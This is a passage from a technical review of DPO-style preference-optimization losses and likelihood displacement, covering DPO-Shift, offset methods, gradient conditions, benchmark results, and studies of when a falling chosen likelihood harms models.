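| DPO | 0.01 | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| WPO | 0.01 | −3.467 | −8.446 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | +0.056 | −9.243 |
| NCA | 0.01 | +0.061 | −7.078 |

At β = 0.1, the likelihood rose for 99.8% of the recordings under APO-zero and 96.0% under NCA, but for none under DPO or WPO. On average, each method moved the likelihood in the same direction when Vu and colleagues used synthetic speech from a stronger model as the chosen responses, and when they repeated both experiments with a second speech model, GPT-SoVITS.

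In the two DPO rows, the recordings have almost the same average implicit reward per token, about −0.035, because their log-probability fell ten times as far when β was ten times smaller. With APO-zero and NCA, the recordings stayed slightly above their original likelihood at both values of β, even as the original model's own speech became much less likely.

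## Trading some margin for a higher chosen likelihood

DPO-Shift (Yang et al., February 2025) changes only one coefficient in the DPO loss, multiplying the rejected response's reward by a factor slightly below 1. This usually leaves the chosen likelihood higher than DPO does, but the margin is somewhat smaller. The factor makes the loss depend on the absolute level of the rewards, whereas subtracting a constant from the margin, as other methods do, does not. *ACPO* is therefore inaccurate in describing DPO-Shift as a constant offset.

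### Constant offsets

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed ODPO because some chosen responses are far better than the rejected ones and others only slightly better. Their loss subtracts an offset Δ from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \Delta)$$

The offset grows with the difference between the two responses' scores, which can come from a classifier or from human ratings. When the offset is zero, ODPO is the same as DPO. In Amini and colleagues' experiments on movie reviews and toxic text, ODPO produced between 57% and 100% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, depending on the task and the amount of data.

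Adding the same constant to both rewards still leaves this loss unchanged. For a single pair, the gradient also has the same direction as DPO's. The offset $\Delta$ changes only the gradient's weight, which becomes $\sigma(\Delta - m)$ for a margin $m$. At a margin of 5, the weight is below 0.01 under DPO and 0.27 with an offset of 4. If a pair's margin grows as both likelihoods fall, an offset keeps them falling for longer.

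*SimPO* (2024) reports results that fit this. Its loss also subtracts a constant, the target margin γ. Raising γ increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but it tended to lower the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose with γ and then fell. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives each pair its own γ, based on a running record of recent margins. Like a fixed γ, this only changes how wide a margin must be before the gradient shrinks.

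### A factor on the rejected reward

The DPO-Shift loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - f\, \hat r_l), \qquad 0 < f < 1$$

Raising both rewards by $c$ now raises the expression in brackets by $(1 - f)\,c$. Writing $s$ for the average of the two rewards and $m$ for the margin separates the two influences:

$$\hat r_w - f\, \hat r_l = \frac{1 + f}{2}\, m + (1 - f)\, s$$

At $f = 0.95$, the margin has a coefficient of 0.975 and the level a coefficient of 0.05, so a unit of margin counts as much as 19.5 units of level. The table shows how this weighting affects the three policies with the same DPO loss.

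| Rewards (chosen, rejected) | DPO | ODPO, Δ = 1 | DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2, −0.8 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.324 | 0.437 |
| −1, −2 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.341 | 0.693 |
| −4, −5 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.387 | 1.701 |

When $f$ is close to 1, the loss barely depends on the absolute level of the rewards. It sets no target for either reward, and a policy can reduce the loss by making both responses less likely. If the chosen reward falls by 1 and the rejected reward by 2, the expression in brackets rises by 0.9 at $f = 0.95$, compared with 1 under DPO. The factor therefore doesn't rule out likelihood displacement, and its effect depends on how the two responses interact during training.

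### When a step raises the chosen likelihood

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. Their inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is positive if a small step that raises one log-probability also raises the other. A small DPO-Shift step moves the parameters along $g_w - f g_l$, so to a first approximation the log-probabilities change by

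$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - f \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - f \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that includes the step size and the weight on the pair. If the inner product is zero or negative, the chosen response always becomes likelier. If it is positive, the chosen response becomes likelier only when

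$$f < \frac{\|g_w\|^2}{\langle g_w, g_l \rangle}$$

Yuan and colleagues derived this condition for DPO, where $f$ is 1. They found that the rejected gradient was often larger than the chosen one, which makes it easier for both likelihoods to fall. *AlphaPO* (2025), which changes the shape of the reward function, has a similar condition, with $f$ replaced by the ratio of the reward's slopes at the rejected and chosen responses.

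Suppose that the chosen gradient has a squared norm of 1, the rejected gradient has a squared norm of 1.2, and their inner product is 1.04. The threshold is then 1/1.04, or about 0.96. In units of $C$, one step changes the log-probabilities as follows:

| f | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.040 | −0.160 | +0.120 |
| 0.95 | +0.012 | −0.100 | +0.112 |
| 0.9 | +0.064 | −0.040 | +0.104 |
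| 0.5 | +0.480 | +0.440 | +0.040 |

At $f = 0.95$, the chosen response becomes more likely instead of less likely, and the step loses only about 7% of its effect on the margin. At 0.5, the rejected response's likelihood rises almost as fast as the chosen one's. Below 0.25, the margin would narrow, which a small DPO step never causes for the pair it uses.

The step direction also equals $f(g_w - g_l) + (1 - f)\, g_w$, which is DPO's direction, scaled down slightly, plus a little supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. Yang and colleagues found an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses were the single word "Female". The two gradients cancel on such a pair, so DPO produces no update from it, but DPO-Shift still makes the answer more likely.

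### Theorem 2.1 and the measured gradients

The main theoretical result in Yang and colleagues, Theorem 2.1, compares one DPO-Shift step with one DPO step from the same parameters. It covers the average log-probability of the chosen responses and a smoothed version of reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. DPO-Shift changes the first by $(1 - f)\,u_1$ relative to DPO and the second by $(1 - f)\,u_2$. Up to positive weights on the pairs, these quantities are

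$$u_1 \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big], \qquad u_2 \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big]$$

Both follow from rewriting the step direction as $(g_w - g_l) + (1 - f)\, g_l$. Compared with DPO, the step adds a small push toward the rejected response. If the two responses are similar, this push also raises the chosen likelihood. It usually raises the rejected likelihood more, which reduces the margin.

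Yang and colleagues measured the signs on UltraFeedback's test set, using a Llama 3-8B model before preference training. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so DPO-Shift's first step leaves their chosen responses more likely than DPO's does. For the other 28.6%, a factor below 1 leaves the chosen likelihood the same as under DPO or lowers it. The quantity in $u_2$ was negative for 81.7% of pairs, so their margin grows less than under DPO. The appendix calls these 81.7% positive, but the negative average in the main text suggests this is a mistake.

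A positive inner product means that the chosen response ends up likelier than it would under DPO, but its likelihood can still fall. Determining how often $f = 0.95$ turns a fall into a rise would require comparing the inner product with the squared norm of the chosen gradient, a comparison that Yang and colleagues do not report.

The theorem is also a first-order result, so it ignores terms that grow with the square of the step size. It assumes that a pair's weight is the same under both methods, which is exactly true only while the rejected reward is zero, as it is at the start of training. And it counts only each pair's effect on its own likelihoods, whereas a real update averages many pairs, and each can change the others' likelihoods.

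This last omission may matter a good deal. The reported averages, $u_1 = 4.84 \times 10^8$ and $u_2 = -4.28 \times 10^9$, imply that the average inner product is less than a fifth of the average squared norm of the rejected gradient. By the one-step condition, DPO would lower the average chosen log-probability at this point only if the chosen gradients were much smaller than the rejected ones. Otherwise, the fall observed in training must come from interactions between pairs or from gradients that change during training.

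### Choosing the factor

The simplest option is to keep $f$ fixed. Yang and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 0.99, along with two schedules. The increasing schedule starts at 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 and rises linearly to 1, so training ends as ordinary DPO. The decreasing schedule starts at 1 and falls to one of the same three values.

Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B were trained for one epoch on either UltraFeedback or Capybara, another preference dataset. Lowering $f$ raised the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected held-out responses but reduced reward accuracy. The trade-off was favorable when $f$ was close to 1. With Llama on UltraFeedback, $f = 0.99$ visibly raised the chosen log-probabilities and left reward accuracy almost unchanged.

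A decreasing schedule that ended at 0.75 gave a better balance than a fixed factor of 0.75. But the schedule's factor averages 0.875, so part of its advantage may come from being closer to DPO. A fixed factor of 0.875 would have been a fairer comparison.

### Results on MT-Bench and against a reference answer

Yang and colleagues evaluated the UltraFeedback models on MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as judge. The table gives a selection of their results.

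| Setting | Qwen 2-7B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.88 | 5.64 |
| DPO | 6.875 | 6.513 |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 6.150 | 6.118 |
| Fixed, 0.65 | 6.494 | 6.314 |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 6.869 | 6.731 |
| Fixed, 0.9 | 6.725 | 6.738 |
| Fixed, 0.95 | 6.875 | 6.444 |
| Increasing from 0.95 | 7.044 | 6.519 |
| Decreasing to 0.95 | 6.944 | 6.606 |

Small factors clearly hurt. All the fixed values from 0.5 to 0.75 scored below DPO with both models, even though they gave the chosen responses the highest likelihoods. There is much less evidence that a factor near 1 helps. Three of the ten fixed values in the full table beat DPO with Llama, but none did with Qwen, where the best one tied.

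Llama's score drops by 0.29 between factors of 0.9 and 0.95, which is more than the best setting's lead over DPO. Yang and colleagues compared 16 DPO-Shift settings per model with a single DPO result, so the highest of the 16 could beat DPO by chance.

The difference in perplexity is much larger. On the chosen responses in UltraFeedback's test set, perplexity (lower for more predictable text) was 4.475 for DPO-Shift at $f = 0.95$ and 18.996 for DPO. On average, DPO-Shift gave each token about four times the probability that DPO did. This confirms that the factor keeps the likelihood of chosen responses higher on unseen data. But at the same factor, DPO-Shift scored below DPO on MT-Bench with Llama and tied with it with Qwen.

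Yang and colleagues argue that MT-Bench does not fully capture alignment with the chosen responses, so they ran a second test to measure it. A compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B compared answers from DPO and DPO-Shift, with the dataset's own answer as a reference. DPO-Shift won consistently when $f$ was close to 1. The researchers told the judge to consider which answer was closer in meaning to the reference, along with helpfulness and accuracy. The closeness criterion favors DPO-Shift, which keeps answers similar to the reference likely. They also told the judge to ignore length and to accept other correct answers to open-ended questions, which makes the test less one-sided.

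DPO is the only preference-training baseline in these experiments. Yang and colleagues explain that many DPO variants show no clear advantage over it and that testing more of them would have taken too many resources. The most useful addition would have been DPO+NLL, because DPO-Shift's step also amounts to DPO plus some fine-tuning on the chosen response. In DPO-Shift, however, the fine-tuning fades along with the weight on the pair, and these results don't show whether that matters.

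*ACPO* uses DPO-Shift at 0.95 as a baseline for two image-and-text models. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, DPO-Shift scored 89.00 with the 14-billion-parameter model, against 86.89 for DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO-Shift scored 86.87 and DPO 86.85. The chosen reward declined less under DPO-Shift than under DPO, and the margins ended up nearly equal. These results may not be independent support for DPO-Shift, because *ACPO* describes it as adding a static offset to the loss. An implementation that did this would be closer to ODPO.

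### Factors above 1

Theorem 2.1 implies that if the inner product is negative, a factor above 1 would improve both the chosen likelihood and the margin relative to DPO. Yang and colleagues suggest computing the sign of the inner product for every training pair in advance, then using a factor below 1 where it is positive and above 1 where it is negative. They left this for future work because it would take a lot of extra code. The signs could also change during training, so a factor chosen at the start might later be wrong.

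Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text when trained on UltraFeedback with such a factor, $f = 1.05$, applied to every pair.

The reason is probably that, with $f = 1.05$, lowering both rewards by $c$ raises the expression in brackets by $0.05c$. Training can therefore lower the loss by making every labeled response less likely, without learning which is better. For example, a policy that gave both responses a reward of −100 would have no margin, but its loss would be only 0.007. APO-down also lowers the level, but its downward push on the chosen response fades as that response's reward falls.

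### Factors that adapt during training

Some later methods also treat the two responses unequally. In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probability of each response. The derivative for the rejected response is $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ times as large in magnitude as the one for the chosen response, so it is the larger of the two when the chosen response is likelier. They propose reweighting the gradients to balance them. *Rethinking DPO* makes a similar point about the rejected term. But the imbalance depends on differentiating with respect to probability, since DPO's derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in magnitude.

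Ma and colleagues also assume that gradients for different responses are almost orthogonal, and report a slightly negative average correlation between them. If this assumption holds, the inner product in the DPO-Shift theorem is close to zero for rare responses, and the factor barely affects the chosen likelihood. Yang and colleagues found a positive inner product for most real preference pairs. The two groups measured different quantities, but the assumption looks doubtful for pairs with similar wording.

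ACPO recomputes the factor for each batch. It sets a target τ of 0.1 per token, summed over both responses, solves $\hat r_w - f\, \hat r_l = \tau$ for $f$, and restricts the result to between 0.3 and 0.95. The researchers intend the factor to stay high until a pair reaches its target and then to shrink, so that training stops lowering the rejected response's likelihood.

The formula has a different effect for all but short responses. Two 50-token responses have a target of 10, and by the time they reach it, the weight on the pair is about 0.00005, so reducing the factor then changes almost nothing. The factor also drops to 0.3 when the rejected reward is slightly above zero, because the solution for $f$ is then negative. ACPO therefore pushes down most weakly on some rejected responses that have become more likely. This may help explain why its chosen rewards rose by about 8.5, roughly twice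 as much as under the DPO-Shift baseline.

*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the one-step condition more directly, to diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in small steps. In these models, the error in predicting the noise takes the place of the negative log-probability. Under the diffusion version of DPO, this error rose for both preferred and rejected images while the gap between the two errors widened.

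Fu and colleagues cap the weight on the rejected image at the preferred gradient's squared norm divided by the inner product, the same ratio that limits $f$. To first order, a step with a weight below the cap doesn't increase the error on the preferred image. Computing the cap from the full gradients increased training time by about 72%, so they estimate it from the gradients at the model's output, which adds almost no time. They then multiply the estimate by a safety margin and limit the weight to at most 1. Because the cap is estimated, the guarantee is only approximate, and they acknowledge that it weakens where the loss curves sharply.

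An experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared a constant weight with the adaptive one. Both measures predict which images people prefer, and higher scores are better.

| Method | PickScore | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.2838 |
| DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 |
| Constant weight on the rejected image | 0.2158 | 0.2803 |
| Adaptive weight, output gradients | 0.2174 | 0.2827 |
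| Adaptive weight, full gradients | 0.2176 | 0.2828 |

The constant weight achieves 63% of the adaptive method's gain over DPO on PickScore and 71% on HPS v2, so most of the benefit comes from simply weakening the push on the rejected image. Supervised fine-tuning does about as well as the adaptive method. This is less surprising because the safety margin in this experiment cut the estimated cap by 90%. When the estimated cap is close to 1, the rejected image keeps only about a tenth of its usual weight, so training is close to fine-tuning on the preferred images alone.

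The rejected images appear more useful with the larger model SDXL, where supervised fine-tuning lowered PickScore from 0.2290 to 0.2228, while DPO with the adaptive weight raised it to 0.2308. The safety margin in that experiment was smaller and cut the estimated cap by 60%.

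## Whether a falling chosen likelihood does harm

Preventing the fall in chosen likelihood is worthwhile only if the fall does harm, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Some see a moderate drop as a normal result of preference training. Others have shown that a drop can lead a model to comply with most of the dangerous requests it was supposed to refuse. On UltraFeedback, DPO-Shift left each token of the chosen responses about four times as likely as DPO did, but its MT-Bench scores at the same setting were no better.

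### Why a fall is likely after fine-tuning

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives the main theoretical case for expecting the chosen likelihood to fall. The argument concerns the common recipe of fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and then using the result as the reference model for DPO.

If the fine-tuning works perfectly, the reference model generates each response exactly as often as it occurs among the chosen ones. The average log-ratio over the chosen responses then cannot exceed zero. By the end of training, their average implicit reward is $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is negative unless DPO has left the model unchanged.

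Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with and without fine-tuning, using Pythia-2.8B and TL;DR summaries. With fine-tuning, the rewards of both responses fell while the margin grew. Without it, the average reward showed little trend and the rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

The argument does not show that the fall is good. The KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, so a policy that moved the same distance toward worse responses would show the same fall. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO moves probability from all the training data to "extrapolated responses", which could cause over-fitting.

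*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* gives a less reassuring explanation, in which part of the fall comes from a gap in the objective. The RLHF objective penalizes drift over all responses, but the DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective that penalizes drift only on the labeled ones. If $t$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability, its share of the penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$. The best policy under the flawed objective therefore cuts every labeled response to at most about 37% of its reference probability, provided that some unlabeled response has at least as high a reward.

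### Win rates at different likelihoods

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether a higher chosen likelihood makes a better model. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC, and tried six values of each method's main coefficient. The data were UltraFeedback and a private set of more than 100,000 pairs covering conversation, code and safety.

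During training, the researchers recorded the average log-likelihood per token of chosen responses in a validation set. They also had the models answer 433 prompts, and used a reward model to compare the answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chatbots. The probability of winning these comparisons was often highest at an intermediate chosen likelihood. On the UltraFeedback results, a quadratic curve had 24% less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger one. The models that combined the highest chosen likelihood with the lowest rejected likelihood did not perform best.

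Shi and colleagues attribute this to diversity. Models with a lower chosen likelihood used more varied wording, which seemed to help with unfamiliar prompts up to a point. To find that point, the researchers tracked the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy first rose as alternatives caught up with the tokens in the chosen responses. It later fell, which they interpret as other tokens overtaking the chosen ones. Win probability often began to drop at about the same time, so they suggest stopping training when entropy starts to fall.

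On the factual questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA, by contrast, models with a higher chosen likelihood answered more accurately, whether the answers were scored by word matching or by GPT-4o. The case for tolerating a fall in chosen likelihood is therefore stronger for open-ended writing than for recalling facts.

### When probability moves to the opposite answer

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They showed both kinds by having a model say, in one token, whether it agreed with a statement. After fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers, such as "No" (chosen) and "Never" (rejected). The table gives the largest drop in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

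| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "no", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
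| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

The size of the drop in chosen likelihood is a poor guide to the harm. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", it almost stopped writing the exact token "Yes", but the tokens that became more likely were the same word with a different capital letter or a leading space. For Gemma, the likelihood of the chosen answer "No" fell by only 0.21, but the answers that became more likely included its opposite, "yes".

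Similar effects appeared in models that were not fine-tuned first, so fine-tuning on the chosen responses cannot be the only cause. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens. A DPO step moves the model's internal state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Any other token becomes more or less likely depending on how well its own vector aligns with that difference.

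An invented example shows how this can favor the opposite answer. Let the first number in each vector stand for disagreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1), whose inner product is −0.2 with "No", −1.24 with "Never" and +0.2 with "Yes". The step widens the margin between "No" and "Never", but it helps "Yes" most, because the subtraction removes the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share. DPO also adjusts the two tokens' own vectors, which helps "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

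For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score of how similar the two responses look to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the model's internal state vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and $s_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l \rangle - \|s_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen likelihood. The formula resembles the condition under which one DPO step lowers that likelihood, but it uses state vectors instead of gradients and needs only one pass of the model over the data.

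Razin and colleagues tested the score on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranging from low to high scores. In all the models they tried, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, but it rose in the lowest-scoring group. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their final state vectors, did not predict the fall.

### Fewer refusals after safety training

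The most serious harm occurred when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so another model picked the better one.

On the training prompts, DPO then lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training rewarded only refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. Lowering the likelihood of one refusal in favor of a similar one had made refusals less likely in general.

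Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rate fell again when more of the data was kept. The model may have changed less because the filtered set was much smaller, but that would not explain why refusals increased.

Adding a fine-tuning term for the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. Constraining the level can therefore prevent this kind of harm, although choosing pairs with clearly different responses worked better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) disputes discarding pairs that cause displacement and instead trains on difficult pairs using a curriculum, which is a planned order of examples.

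Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, and conclude that displacement in that setting "may often be benign".

### Answers that are right or wrong

Mathematics and other reasoning tasks seem more exposed to harm, because few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this argument and cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on such tasks. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that ranking one response above another is enough for creative writing but not for reasoning, where the model must become more likely to give the correct answer. In its own DPO run, the reward of the chosen responses no longer grew steadily in the later stages, while the reward of the rejected responses fell sharply.

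Neither argument shows that a fall in likelihood lowers accuracy. A problem may have one correct answer but thousands of correct written solutions, and probability that one solution loses can go to another correct one. Only sampling new solutions and grading them shows whether the model has become worse at the task.

### How a few tokens can lower a whole response

Even a large fall in a response's likelihood may affect very little of its text. Im and colleagues examined the log-ratio of every token after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Most were between −2.5 and +2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10, so a few outliers accounted for much of the fall.

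In a 400-token response, a single token with a log-ratio of −10 lowers the total log-ratio about as much as a 2.5% loss of probability on every token, but the two cases are quite different in practice. If the model has only stopped opening its answers with a particular word, the rest of the response may be nearly as likely as before when it follows a different opening. Im and colleagues think such concentrated drops explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen responses less likely.

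They nevertheless found benefits from preventing the fall. Their penalty on changes in the pair's combined probability uses each response's average per-token probability:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

When the combined probability has dropped, the gradient acts most strongly on the least likely tokens, so it mainly corrects these outliers. Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

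These gains do not isolate the effect of the chosen likelihood, because the modified DPO also divides log-probabilities by response length, which ordinary DPO does not. SimPO already divides by length, so adding the penalty to SimPO is a cleaner comparison. But in that comparison the chosen likelihood stayed about the same, and the main change was a much lower rejected likelihood.

### What changes along with the likelihood

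Comparisons across models have a similar problem, because training changes many things at once. Many of the points in Shi and colleagues' data are checkpoints from the same runs. Under DPO and IPO, the chosen likelihood falls as training continues, while win probability first rises and then drops if training goes on too long. This would produce a peak in win probability at an intermediate likelihood even if the likelihood had no effect on quality.

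Distance from the reference model is especially hard to separate from the level of the chosen likelihood. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all over-optimize across a range of KL divergences, meaning that quality declines as training continues to improve the objective. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen responses, the average fall in their log-likelihood is approximately a KL divergence. A graph of quality against chosen likelihood may therefore mostly show how quality changes with distance.

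Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three families of 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at many values of β. For LLaMA-2-7B, the margin and performance on logic tests had a correlation of −0.91, so choosing the model with the widest margin would tend to select a poor reasoner. The other two families responded differently to β, so a correlation found in one family may not hold in another.

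Shi and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between response length and chosen likelihood (−0.11 for the 7B model and +0.20 for the 35B model). This makes length a less likely explanation, but the test measures only straight-line relationships, and the relationship between likelihood and win probability was curved.

A better experiment would set the level directly. Every run would start from the same model and use the same data. One penalty would hold the margin at a fixed target, and another would hold the average of the chosen and rejected rewards at a target that differs between runs. Researchers would compare runs with equal response length and equal KL divergence from the reference model, repeat them with several random seeds, and sample from each model to see which responses had gained probability. The training schedule should also be the same, since Pollanen found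 that damage from a high β persisted after β was lowered.

Two difficulties would remain. First, at a fixed margin, lowering the chosen reward lowers the rejected reward by the same amount, so a second set of runs would need to hold the rejected reward fixed and let the margin vary. Second, if the chosen responses are typical of the reference model's output, their average log-ratio determines $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, so this distance can't be held constant while the chosen reward changes. Researchers would have to match $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ instead, which averages over the policy's own responses, or use responses written by other models. No known study controls margin, length and distance together.

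### Results from 2026

Without such an experiment, the most recent comparisons give little reason to assume that every fall is harmful. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proposes SquaredPO, a loss that divides β by the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability, so β doubles when a chosen response falls to half its reference probability. SquaredPO reduced displacement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the researchers describe the model's performance only as competitive with DPO's. If displacement were greatly reducing DPO's quality on these tests, removing most of it should have produced a clearer gain.

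*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 DPO variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO, which includes a fine-tuning term on the chosen response, scored highest, at 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO. With only five seeds and a strict threshold of p = 0.0026, even this four-point difference was not significant (p = 0.013). The result doesn't establish that the variants are equally good, though the paper advises developers that ordinary DPO is safe to use.

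A remedy for falling chosen likelihood may matter mostly when DPO has gone badly wrong. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), which aims to suppress the rejected response while preserving the chosen one, tests an added component called RC. With Mistral-7B, RC raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 but left SimPO's at 36.4. Without RC, the DPO model scored only 22.7 on ARC, a multiple-choice test on which guessing typically earns about 25, though its GSM8K score was normal. Most of DPO's gain came from repairing that failure.

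Keeping the chosen responses likely doesn't guarantee that other abilities survive, according to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the newest of these studies. It trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using length-normalized DPO with a fine-tuning term. Over eight seeds, the average log-ratio per token ended at +0.05 for chosen responses and −14.2 for rejected ones. The researcher then tested three tasks with exact answers:

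| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in log-probability per token, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The chosen likelihood did not predict the 30-point drop in the last row. The preference data contained no examples of that task, and the model began to output made-up category names. On extraction, correct answers became slightly less likely, but the likelihood of incorrect answers in the same format fell two to three times as much, so accuracy held up. The study covers a single small model and includes no run without the fine-tuning term, so the cause of the drop remains unknown.

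The table also shows that tool calls lost almost as much likelihood as sorting but far less accuracy. This is only tentative evidence that the size of a fall is a poor guide to the harm, because the likelihoods in the table come from a 16-bit version of the model, while the accuracy tests used a compressed 4-bit version. In the 4-bit version, measured from the 20th training step, the log-likelihood of correct answers fell by 1.59 per token on sorting but only 0.22 on tool calls. Over the same period, accuracy on tool calls rose from 91.9% to 95.2% despite the fall in likelihood.

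## Which direction suits data stronger or weaker than the model

Training a model to write like the chosen responses in a preference dataset can make it worse, even if every label is correct. This would happen if, for example, the chosen responses were worth 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's own answers usually 9. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use this example to argue that developers should compare the data with the model before picking a loss. They recommend APO-zero, which raises the likelihood of the chosen responses, if those responses are better than the model's own, and APO-down, which lowers it, if they are worse.

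A weaker model, whose answers are worth 5, could still learn a lot from the same chosen responses. Under this rule, a developer may need APO-zero for one model and APO-down for another, even with the same dataset.

### The rule in one dimension

A toy calculation, invented here and not taken from any paper, helps to check the rule. Suppose that responses differ only in quality, that the quality of the model's responses is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and that training can only change μ. The log-probability of a response of quality $y$ is then $-(y - \mu)^2/2$ plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to μ is $y - \mu$. Raising the likelihood of a response of quality 8 therefore lowers μ if the model starts at μ = 9 and raises it if the model starts at μ = 5.

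Multiplying these slopes by each loss's pushes at the start of training gives the initial force on μ, leaving out the common factor β:

| Objective | Initial force on μ | Model at 9 | Model at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | $y_w - \mu$ | −1 | +3 |
| DPO | $(y_w - y_l)/2$ | +1 | +1 |
| APO-zero | $(y_w - y_l)/4$ | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| APO-down | $(\mu - y_l)/4$ | +0.75 | −0.25 |

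Supervised fine-tuning behaves as the example predicts. DPO and APO-zero improve both models at first, because only the difference between the two responses matters early on. Under APO-zero, the push away from the 6 later fades faster than the pull toward the 8. At β = 0.1, the mean of the model that starts at 9 stops rising at about 12.4 (the toy scale has no maximum), whereas under DPO it keeps rising.

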